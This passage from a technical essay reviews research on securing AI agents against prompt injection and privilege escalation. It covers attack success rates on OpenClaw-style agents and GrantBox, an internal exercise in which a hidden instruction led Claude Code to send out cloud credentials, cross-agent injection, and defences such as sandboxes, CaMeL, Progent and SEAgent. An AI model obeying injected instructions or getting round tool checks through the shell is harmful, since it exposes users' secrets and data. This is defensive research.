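3. The agent has no trusted clock. A false date in a note changed nothing in 30 runs, because the models looked at the computer's clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A false time could make an expired certificate look valid.
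4. Errors reach the model as ordinary text and not as codes, so whoever controls the wording can influence what the agent does next.
5. Tokens cost money, and an operating system's limits on memory or processor time do not cap the bill.

This conclusion seems too strong for most of the list. Li and colleagues propose an append-only log kept outside the agent, a clock reading supplied by the harness, verification of restored sessions, and a token budget that stops a task. These are familiar ideas, and the first three are mostly privilege separation again, because they take a job away from the part of the program that strangers can influence. Error messages are harder to deal with. Li and colleagues suggest that the harness should handle error codes before the model sees them, but a model repairing a failed build also needs to read what went wrong, and that text may come from a stranger.

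### Is the model a user or a processor?

Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. They also compare the model's context to memory, saved files to disk storage, and the gateway that receives messages to the network interface. Li and colleagues instead treat the agent's management of files, processes and network connections as the operating system. They treat the model and its context as the processor and leave both off their map.

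The two papers agree that protection must not depend on the model behaving well, but their analogies suggest different ways to assign privileges. The first treats the model as a user, so the natural step is to give it an account with few rights and have the harness enforce them. The second treats it as a processor, which runs each program with that program's privileges, so the agent's rights should depend on whose text the model is acting on. Li and colleagues therefore want rules that prevent a tool result or a file from authorising an action by itself. This is closer to what Hardy wanted for the compiler, but it is harder to build because the model reads text from all its sources together.

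The choice also affects what the inventory includes. Because Pirch and colleagues count the context as memory, they ask whether one user's conversation can leak into another's, which the other map doesn't cover. Li and colleagues, with their longer list, noticed the missing clock and token budget, which are not among the nine mechanisms in the earlier paper. An owner would benefit from asking both sets of questions.

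They also studied different products. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, reasoning that these run in a more tightly controlled environment. The experiments above support that for Codex CLI's kernel sandbox in its normal modes, but not for bypass mode.

### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues checked OpenClaw and three related agents for nine protections that operating systems provide. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot has a core loop of under 6,000 lines, and NemoClaw is Nvidia's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

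None of the four agents had anything like process isolation for the context, so one tool's output was still in the context when the model called the next tool. They also had no reliable way to keep data from acting as instructions. Sandboxing was off by default in OpenClaw and optional in Nanobot. IronClaw sandboxed the tools it called directly, and NemoClaw sandboxed the entire agent. IronClaw also had four coarse permissions for sandboxed tools and a list of permitted web addresses, and its core was written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. NemoClaw filtered network traffic more thoroughly and restricted which file paths the agent could use, but it still let the agent register arbitrary tools. Nanobot came closest to a small trusted base. Most agents kept their logs in ordinary files that a malicious tool could overwrite.

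The researchers tested these protections with sixteen attacks. The attacker was either someone who could message the agent or the author of a skill it had installed. Each test began from a clean copy of a virtual machine, and a monitor attached to the Linux kernel recorded file and network activity, so the result did not depend on the agent's own account of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. The table shows how many of the attacks that applied to each agent succeeded.

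| Protection under test | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tool calls and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing of code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Filtering of messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
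| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

All four agents revealed one user's secret to another user, and all four could be made to message a third person who had never written to them. IronClaw's total was low partly because it has fewer features, which made four of the attacks impossible to try. Nanobot did as well as IronClaw when its optional sandbox was on, as its documentation recommends.

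The most useful comparison is between OpenClaw and NemoClaw, because NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container. The container reduced the number of successful sandboxing attacks from five to one, but all five attacks on isolation between users and skills still worked. The comparison is not exact, because the two used different chat services. Putting the whole agent in a container protects the host computer quite well but does little to protect the agent's users from one another.

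These results came from an open-weight model, qwen3.5-122b-a10b. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models and concluded that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial part of the attacks. That is fair for IronClaw, where the number of successful attacks stayed at seven with two Gemini 2.5 models and fell to six with GPT-5.5. But the model mattered a great deal for OpenClaw, where the number fell from sixteen to nine and eleven with the Gemini models and to five with GPT-5.5.

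Still, the researchers did not adapt their OpenClaw attacks to the new models, to save money, and an attacker might make more effort. They did adapt their IronClaw attack when Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret, and a simple change was enough to make it comply. GPT-5.5 resisted better, but it also read the secret and only redacted it in the answer. The agent had the same access to the secret in each case.

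### OpenClaw's vulnerability record

By late April 2026, CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, listed more than 100 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 602 security advisories that the project itself published between 31 January and 15 May, or almost six a day. The two counts are compatible because a project can publish an advisory for a flaw that has no CVE number.

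The researchers recovered the vulnerable source code for 446 of the advisories, of which 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. The largest group was 77 vulnerabilities that let someone bypass an authorisation check. Another 31 let someone reach files outside the intended directory, and 30 let someone inject commands. Most of these are familiar programming faults in the harness, which a better model would not fix. They are especially serious here because every part of the harness runs with the agent's full privileges.

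A high count shows where to look, but not that OpenClaw is worse than a less popular agent, because the count partly reflects how many people are looking. Zhang and colleagues examined each point where data enters the harness, passes to a tool or leaves for the network, and asked what an attacker controls there, what privileged operation follows, and which component should check it. A check may come too late, for example if the harness runs a skill's setup code before checking whether the skill has permission.

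They turned the answers into rules for two programs that scan source code for flaws. With their standard rules, the scanners flagged 22% and 14% of the 217 advisories the researchers had set aside for testing, and with the new rules they flagged 67% and 75%. The scoring was generous, because any warning in a file that the repair later changed counted as a success. On the current version of OpenClaw, each scanner produced at least about 3,500 warnings with its new rules, and only 6 of the 50 the researchers inspected by hand were correct. The scanners also cannot detect when a list of forbidden commands lacks an entry, because the code looks the same either way. So a scan can suggest places for the inventory to cover, but someone who knows what the agent is meant to do still has to fill it in.

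### When the model is the only check

In an accurate inventory, the model will be the only check listed for many actions. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, measured how much protection the model alone gives. Their test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to ten real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud computers, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests, which needed 5.67 tools on average, and 50 hijacking cases, each of which gives a plausible reason for a harmful instruction. They tested each model on 500 combinations of a request and a hijacking case in each of two agent designs, with no defences added.

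In the first design, ReAct, the agent picks each tool after seeing the last result, and attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average. In the second, Plan-and-Execute, the agent writes a complete plan before it starts, and the average fell to 79.05%. Planning makes it easier to notice an instruction that does not belong, but it did not help every model.

| Model | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|
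| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

All four models were available in March 2026 and are now old. By October, Li and colleagues were testing agents with gpt-6.1-sol. Current models may well resist these attacks better, but the pattern of refusals will probably change less than the percentages. Especially when they had a plan, the models were more likely to ask for confirmation before destroying data or disrupting a cloud service than before doing less visible damage, such as marking unfinished tasks as done. An owner who relies on the model for protection is therefore less protected against damage that is harder to notice.

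Even a much lower rate would not make the model a reference monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can often try again. An inventory should not list the model's expected refusal as a check.

### An example inventory

The table below is a short inventory for Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in bypass mode, based on the findings of Li and colleagues. Gemini CLI is a good example because some of its tools have their own checks. Other versions and modes would have different entries.

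| Action | What checks it | Way around the check |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file outside the workspace | The file tool | A shell command |
| Fetch a page from an internal server | The fetch tool | A shell command |
| Change the agent's own settings file | Nothing | None needed |
| Save a note that later sessions load as instructions | Nothing | None needed |
| Resume a saved session | The harness, for format only | A forged record in the right format |
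| Write files through a sub-agent | The same checks as for the parent | The same as for the parent |
| Pass a sub-agent's report to the main model | The harness, which encodes the report so that it cannot imitate another sender | None found |
| Read a secret belonging to another process of the same user | Nothing; the model masked the secret in its answers | None needed |
| Spend tokens | Nothing | None needed |

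A well-known Unix remedy for the first two rows is to apply the restriction to the process, so that it covers the shell and everything the shell starts. This matters even more for an agent that writes its own tools, because a script it saves will normally run through the shell and, like any other shell command, avoid the checks in the file and fetch tools. An inventory organised by tool would need a new row for every script, while one organised by process and resource would stay the same. The rows on notes and saved sessions need a different remedy, because the agent is allowed to write those files and the danger comes from what a later session does with them.

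## Deciding which part of the agent runs without privileges

OpenSSH could remove privileges from the code that parses data from unauthenticated users because that code decides almost nothing. The unprivileged worker passes a name and a password to the privileged monitor, which decides whether they are valid.

In an agent, the language model reads untrusted data and also chooses the actions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which describes a design for coding agents, classifies the user's request, the developer's instructions and the user's private settings as trusted, and everything from the code repository or a command's output as untrusted. Because the model reads trusted and untrusted text together, the design treats every tool call the model makes as an untrusted request, which the harness checks against permissions stored outside the conversation.

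This gives the model the worker's role, but the agent does its useful work through those requests. OpenSSH's monitor can refuse nearly everything and still let people log in. A harness that refused to edit files, run commands or send messages would be safe, but the agent would be useless. If the harness allows these actions, a hijacked model can use them too.

Developers have published three main ways to divide an agent. The first runs the code the model writes in a sandbox and leaves the agent loop outside. The second runs the loop and the code together in a virtual machine. The third uses two models and gives no tools to the one that reads untrusted text.

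### A sandbox around the code

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first two divisions in three of the company's products. Willison (2026) welcomed it because makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly.

The chat service claude.ai runs the model's code on Anthropic's servers, in a container under gVisor, which handles the container's system calls in place of the host's kernel. The container's files last for one session, and the code can't reach the user's computer. Anthropic's engineers were therefore mostly concerned with protecting their own servers and isolating customers from one another. The drawback is that the agent has no permanent workspace and can't work on files on the user's computer.

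The coding agent Claude Code runs on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but asked for permission to write files, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox that uses operating system mechanisms, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. A command in the sandbox can read files and can write inside the workspace, but by default it has no network access. Permission requests fell by 84%. The sandbox's restrictions apply to the process, so they also cover any script the model writes.

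The agent's loop stays outside the sandbox, and so does the model's access to its other tools. If a sandboxed command prints a secret, the output goes back to the model, which may be able to send it somewhere by another route. A privileged process outside the sandbox also decides whether to sandbox each command, and unlike OpenSSH's monitor, it can make exceptions. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get this process to run a command outside the sandbox.

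### Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic built Cowork for general office work. Its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so the company wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The first version ran the entire agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own kernel, file system and processes. The only folders from the host computer visible inside the virtual machine were the one the user had selected and the .claude folder, which holds settings. Cowork could mount a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The user's credentials stayed in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine received only a limited token for the session.

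The agent loop ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user, and no process outside could grant it an exception. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms, two of which operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if the agent became root inside the machine.

This design confines the effects of faults in both the harness and the model's code to the virtual machine. Someone who exploited a parsing error in the loop would be inside that machine, not on the user's computer. But nothing is separated within the machine, so a model that has just read a hostile document still has all of the agent's privileges and can damage the mounted folder or use any outside service the user has connected. A disclosed leak of workspace files from Cowork did not require an escape from the virtual machine.

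Anthropic later moved the loop out of the virtual machine and onto the host. With the loop inside, Cowork stopped working entirely if the virtual machine failed to start, whereas a loop on the host could still answer the user and help find the fault. The company also moved out the local tool servers, because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and some needed to connect to programs on the host, such as databases. Anthropic now treats a local tool server like any other software a user installs, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

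According to Anthropic, moving the loop had "minimal security impact", because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the model's code can reach. That is fair for the code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a help page for administrators, explains that in local sessions the loop itself reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local tool servers directly on the device. The application's own permission system, rather than the virtual machine, checks these actions. A mistake in that system, or in the code that parses a web page, now affects the host.

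Anthropic reports that standard components such as the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, have been dependable, while the parts its engineers built around them have failed. The permission system is one of those parts.

By October 2026 Anthropic had changed the design again, and Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default. On individual plans, sessions run locally only for tasks that users started on their device before 6 October.

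| | First version | Later local version | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In a virtual machine on the user's computer | On the user's computer, outside the virtual machine | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Code that the model writes | In the same virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In the same sandbox as the loop |
| Local tool servers | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | On the user's computer, if the administrator allows them |
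| User's files | In mounted folders | In connected folders, which the loop can open directly | In connected folders, which the desktop app opens on request |
| Credentials | In the computer's keychain | In the computer's keychain | Connector tokens outside the sandbox, short-lived session tokens inside |

So the loop and the code run together again, but on a machine that has nothing else belonging to the user on it. Each session has its own sandbox, which the service destroys when the session ends. A proxy outside the sandbox controls all outgoing traffic, and Anthropic's servers make the calls to connected services, so the tokens for those services never enter the sandbox.

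The desktop app has taken on part of the role of OpenSSH's monitor. When a cloud session needs a local file, it must request the file through the app, which opens only connected folders and checks each call against the user's permissions. Running the session in the cloud reduces privacy, because any local file the agent opens now goes to Anthropic's servers.

### One model to read and another to act

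A sandbox or virtual machine limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but untrusted text can still determine what the agent does within those limits. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed to prevent this by dividing the work between a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and has tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has none. An ordinary program, the controller, passes messages between them and carries out the actions.

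Suppose the user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and reports only that it is ready. The privileged model instructs the controller to show the user $VAR2, and the controller fills in the text. The privileged model receives the variable names but never the text of the email or its summary. Willison allowed one exception, which lets the privileged model receive the quarantined model's answer if the controller can verify it, such as one category from a fixed list.

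This is closer to OpenSSH's division than to either of Anthropic's. The quarantined model is the worker, which handles hostile input and can do nothing else. But OpenSSH's monitor can safely read what its worker sends, because it checks for a user name or a password in a known format. An arbitrary answer from the quarantined model could hijack the privileged model, so the privileged model has to work without seeing the answer.

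Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model defeats it. It also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested that assumption during an internal exercise by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, hidden among ordinary setup steps, to read a file of cloud credentials and send it to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A quarantined model would not have helped, because the instructions arrived as the user's own. There is good reason to combine this division with one of the others, since limits on file access and network traffic would have helped.

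### CaMeL

Willison's pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data that the actions use. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, pointed this out in their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and if someone has planted instructions in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then send the document to the attacker, even though it never read the planted instructions.

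Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the CaMeL system adds two things to the pattern. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of Python, before anything reads the untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.

For example, a user might ask the agent to remind Bob of the next day's meeting, using the address given in the latest email. The privileged model writes a program with three steps:

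1. Fetch the last email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, which must have the form of an email address.
3. Send a reminder to that address, with a subject and body that the privileged model has already written.

The program is already written when the interpreter fetches the email, so text in the email can't add a fourth step or change the reminder. It can still change the address. But the interpreter has tagged the email as untrusted, and it tags the address the same way because it came from the email. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy, such as allowing mail only to known addresses. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user.

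CaMeL comes close to Hardy's repair for the confused deputy, which is hard to apply to an ordinary agent. It turns the model's next action back into a line of code with separate arguments, so the interpreter can check the source of each one. Like Hardy's compiler, it still needs somebody to decide what should be allowed. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and may grow tired of approving exceptions.

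*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal proofs to compare the two designs on a small example. Without tags, an injection can make the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Tags block that reply whatever the quarantined model outputs, but an attacker who can see the contents of refused requests can still learn something about the notes.

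Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a plan the interpreter follows. If the plan is to cancel a booking when an email reports a change of date and to confirm it otherwise, the sender can choose between the two but can't make the agent do anything that is in neither branch. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified cases in which CaMeL's interpreter wrongly leaves a value tagged as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition.

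### Tests on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and wrote that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. In later tests, other researchers also found that it stops nearly all of these attacks, but the agents completed far fewer tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. In one comparison in *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL with its policies switched on reduced successful attacks from 28.3% to 0.4%, but it also reduced completed tasks from 87.0% to 40.4%. Both papers proposed rival designs, so their researchers had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL.

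Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had the opposite incentive, since one of them, Ilia Shumailov, had helped create CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they gave the privileged model a full description of what each tool returns, because it has to write code for results it hasn't seen. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. The researchers left the policies off, so no actions were refused, and the losses come from fixing the plan and hiding the data.

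They also extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Without CaMeL, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. It is therefore hard to tell from the benchmark's fixed attacks whether CaMeL helps a strong model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because in a large public competition, attackers who could adapt their attacks had some success against every leading model.

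### Agents that pass work to other agents

The attacks that still succeeded in this test all crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants and then asks a notification agent to send a summary to Julie on Slack. Each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. The first two agents handle an instruction planted in the database as data, so it can't affect their plans. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treats the message as its user's request. That model then writes a plan that also emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

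Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message into an instruction, which the next privileged model may read, and a set of values, which it may not. Their interpreter rejects any instruction that contains anything from a tool. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. An owner whose agent starts sub-agents therefore has to keep instructions and values separate in the messages between them, as well as protect each sub-agent.

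Other work has applied the pattern to new settings or relaxed it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts it to agents that use a screen and mouse, and *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) argues for writing a web agent's whole program before it sees the website. *PlanGuard* (2026) lets an ordinary, exposed agent keep its tools, but compares each action with a list from a planner that has seen only the user's request. If an action doesn't match, another model reads the exposed agent's explanation and judges whether the action fits the request. An injection may have influenced that explanation, so the final check is no longer isolated.

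Anthropic's products use a weaker form of protection. In Claude Code and Cowork, a small model can inspect a tool's result, but the result then goes to the main model, which has the tools. Anthropic also says that sub-agents can read untrusted content and return structured facts to the main agent. It warns that the main agent may trust a sub-agent's report more than a raw web page because the report seems to come from another part of the same system, a problem similar to the one in the database example.

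### When the next step depends on the data

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the tasks that failed under CaMeL did so because the plan was fixed too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, while CaMeL's interpreter can follow only the branches the privileged model wrote in advance. Some tasks cannot be planned beforehand. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user whose manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email. The user tells the agent to take care of whatever the email asks for, pay from the team account and let Jane know when it is done. The user has chosen the sender, the subject and the account, but the work depends on what the email says.

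*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose planner has only read-only tools. If a test fails unexpectedly, the agent reruns the planner with the current state of the code. The planner can't change anything itself, which helps prevent accidents. But it reads the code it is planning for, so hostile text in that code can influence the new plan, which then guides an agent that has many privileges.

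Trident lets the planner make new plans without seeing the raw text. It uses one model to plan, another to read untrusted data, and a third to write the rules for the task from the user's request before anything reads the email. The planner can query the reading model with questions whose possible answers are fixed in advance, such as whether the email contains an invoice. It receives everything else as a sealed value, which it can pass to a tool but not read. The account number for a payment comes from the company's own records, so a hostile email could at most redirect the payment to another approved supplier.

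On a new benchmark of 45 such tasks, Trident completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model, and its average was higher than that of any other defence in the comparison. It can't help with a request such as "Do what Jane's email says", because no rule could then always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants.

Trident would also need changes to support an agent that makes its own tools. An administrator writes its basic policy before deployment, and every call has to match a rule that names a tool, so a tool the agent has just written has no rule. Either the administrator would have to add one, or the agent would have to run the new tool through an existing tool such as a shell, whose rule would then cover any command the agent chose to run.

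### Writing a tool after reading a stranger's text

Fixing a bug is the closest well-tested case to writing a tool based on outside information. The agent reads a report that anyone could have written and produces code that somebody will run. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces its approach to Provos and colleagues' work on OpenSSH. It points out that strict separation is impractical for bug fixing, because a privileged model that can't read the report has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files contains the bug.

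In one design, the quarantined model can pass on numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. For a bug report, it returns the type of error, the probable size of the repair, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that has not read the bug report uses these details to write three plans. A judge that has read it picks a plan by number, and the privileged model then works from that plan and the list of code locations.

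| Task | Completed without the division | Completed with it | Successful attacks without it | Successful attacks with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The division doesn't measurably reduce the agent's performance when the privileged model needs only a score or a meeting time. On the 180 bugs, the agent makes about a third fewer successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in the bug reports, which don't fit into numbers and lists. They expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely where a model can work out the missing information from the code, but less so where only the report describes how the program should behave. The attacker can still mislead the agent by getting the quarantined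 model to return the wrong lines.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) relax the restriction by letting the exposed model send short hints in ordinary language. They report high success on software tasks while preventing the attacks they tried. But the security now depends on the observation that attacking the strongest models usually requires a long text. Someone could find an attack that works with a short text, and the agent would then be less secure even though nothing in it had changed.

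Both designs treat the bug report as hostile and the repository as safe. The privileged model reads the source files and the output of its commands directly. *Authority Is Not a String* classifies both as untrusted, since anyone who contributes to a project can put text in its files. The zero in the table therefore applies only to attacks through the report. An agent that writes tools will often install a package and read its documentation or error messages, and neither design keeps that text away from the privileged model.

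The documentation is a problem even if the agent treats it as hostile. Suppose the owner wants a tool that downloads invoices from a supplier's website. CaMeL's privileged model would have to write the tool before anything had read the site's documentation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that a quarantined model could convert the documentation into a strict description of the available functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. The privileged model could then write the right calls, but it wouldn't see the documentation's examples or prose explanations. If only the prose mentions that invoices appear a day late, the tool may miss some.

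The division works much better for deciding whether to write something at all. *L3M* (2026) describes an agent system that can extend itself. In one example, a separate program fetches a bug report and asks a fresh model with no privileges whether it describes a new fault in the parser. The program then passes on one of three preset words. A hostile report can change the word but can't send any other instruction. *L3M* notes that this helps only if the main agent doesn't also fetch the report.

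The quarantined model could also write the tool, since it has read the documentation. Under CaMeL's rules, its code would be untrusted data like any other answer. The harness could still run the code in a sandbox with access only to the supplier's website and an empty folder, much as Bernstein confined his picture converter. A hostile page could then produce false invoices, which the supplier's website could have done anyway. But the privileged model couldn't review the code before giving it more access, because reading the names and comments in it would expose the model to the stranger's text.

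## Limiting what the unprivileged part may ask for

Removing a model's privileges does little good if the model can request any action and have it carried out. Before a user logs in, OpenSSH's worker can make only a few requests, each in a format that the monitor can check. Most agents, however, have a shell tool, which accepts any command the operating system can run.

### Why a list of allowed commands is weak

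A monitor only has to check whether a user name and password match, but with a shell command it has to work out from the text what the command will do. This is harder because the shell is a programming language, with variables, loops and several ways to join commands.

Listing the programs an agent may run helps less than one might expect, because the arguments often determine what a program does. The find command normally searches for files, but some arguments make it delete them or run another program, so an owner who allows find with any arguments allows the agent to do those things too.

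Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows how much work it takes to match rules against command text. An owner can allow, deny or require a prompt for commands that match a pattern, such as every command that begins with "git log". Claude Code splits joined commands and checks each part. It ignores certain wrappers, such as one that sets a time limit, and does not apply a general rule for find to the arguments that delete files. It always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters, because its analysis does not extend past that length.

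Even so, the documentation calls patterns that try to constrain arguments "fragile". For example, a rule that allows downloads only from GitHub fails to match a GitHub download if an option comes before the address. The owner sees an extra prompt when an allow rule misses a command, but a command that a deny rule misses may run. The documentation warns that a deny rule of this kind "isn't a security boundary around the program". Lecture slides from UT Austin describe these patterns as guardrails against accidents and note that rules about tool calls do not govern the processes those calls start.

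The gap is wider if the agent can edit what an allowed command runs. For example, "npm test" runs whatever test script the project defines, so an agent that can change the script can make the command do something else. *L3M* describes a narrower interface for builds. A person approves a Makefile, which is a file of build commands, and the harness records a hash of that file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls. The agent can then request the build but can't supply arguments. An edit to any of those files cancels the approval.

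Taking away the shell limits what an agent can do. On 37 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 running in L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when it had a shell, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance. Several groups have therefore looked for something between a fixed table of requests and an unrestricted command line.

### Progent: a model writes the rules and a program enforces them

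*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and can restrict its arguments, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. The check doesn't use a model, so hostile text can't influence it. OpenSSH's monitor exits after a forbidden request, but Progent returns an error and lets the agent try something else.

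A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside text. Suppose the user tells the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. An instruction injected into such an email can likewise lead the model to request permission to send the user's mail to a stranger.

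Progent deals with this by comparing the old policy with the new one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. If the model proposes a new policy P′ that allows no additional calls, so that A(P′) ⊆ A(P), Progent applies it automatically. If P′ allows even one call that P did not, it needs approval, however many other calls it removes. A solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, makes the comparison. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

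With GPT-4o as both agent and rule writer, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the attack success rate only slightly.

These results are weak evidence about the approval step, because the approver in these runs accepted every request, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore show that GPT-4o wrote good rules, even after reading hostile text. A policy written from the user's request alone, and never updated, had already reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and each request to widen it, no attacks succeeded.

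*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a hostile tool result may cause an update that loosens the policy. The approval step prevents such updates only if the approver refuses them. Progent also can't stop an attack that stays within the policy, such as a product page that gets the agent to prefer that product.

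Owners can add Progent to a finished agent as a proxy, but it then doesn't check the agent's built-in tools, which in a coding agent usually include the shell. A developer can cover those tools by building Progent into the agent, but a rule for the shell would still have to match a pattern against the command text, with the weaknesses described above. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Such failures could be more common with an agent that names and describes its own tools.

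### SEAgent: rules about where information came from

Progent's rules apply to one call at a time. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which instead decides whether to allow a call based on what the agent has read. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which central rules bind every program, whatever its user or author prefers.

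SEAgent builds a graph of each task, with an arrow wherever information passes between the user, an agent, a tool or a database. Before a tool runs, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that can change something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another blocks email once the agent has read sensitive personal data. Because paths can pass through several agents, the rules also apply when an untrusted agent asks a trusted one to act for it.

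Developers write these rules, and somebody has to label every tool with what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. In the experiments, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. If no rule in the policy matches an action, SEAgent allows it, whereas Progent would block it.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of prompt injection. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured the loss of useful work on a different benchmark, API-Bank. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the API-Bank tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed more.

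SEAgent clears the agent's context after each exchange with the user, and a memory module restores whatever the next request needs. With this module on, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%, a difference Ji and colleagues call modest. The drop was larger for tasks with two tools, from 74.39% to 50.00%, while correctness rose for tasks with three or more.

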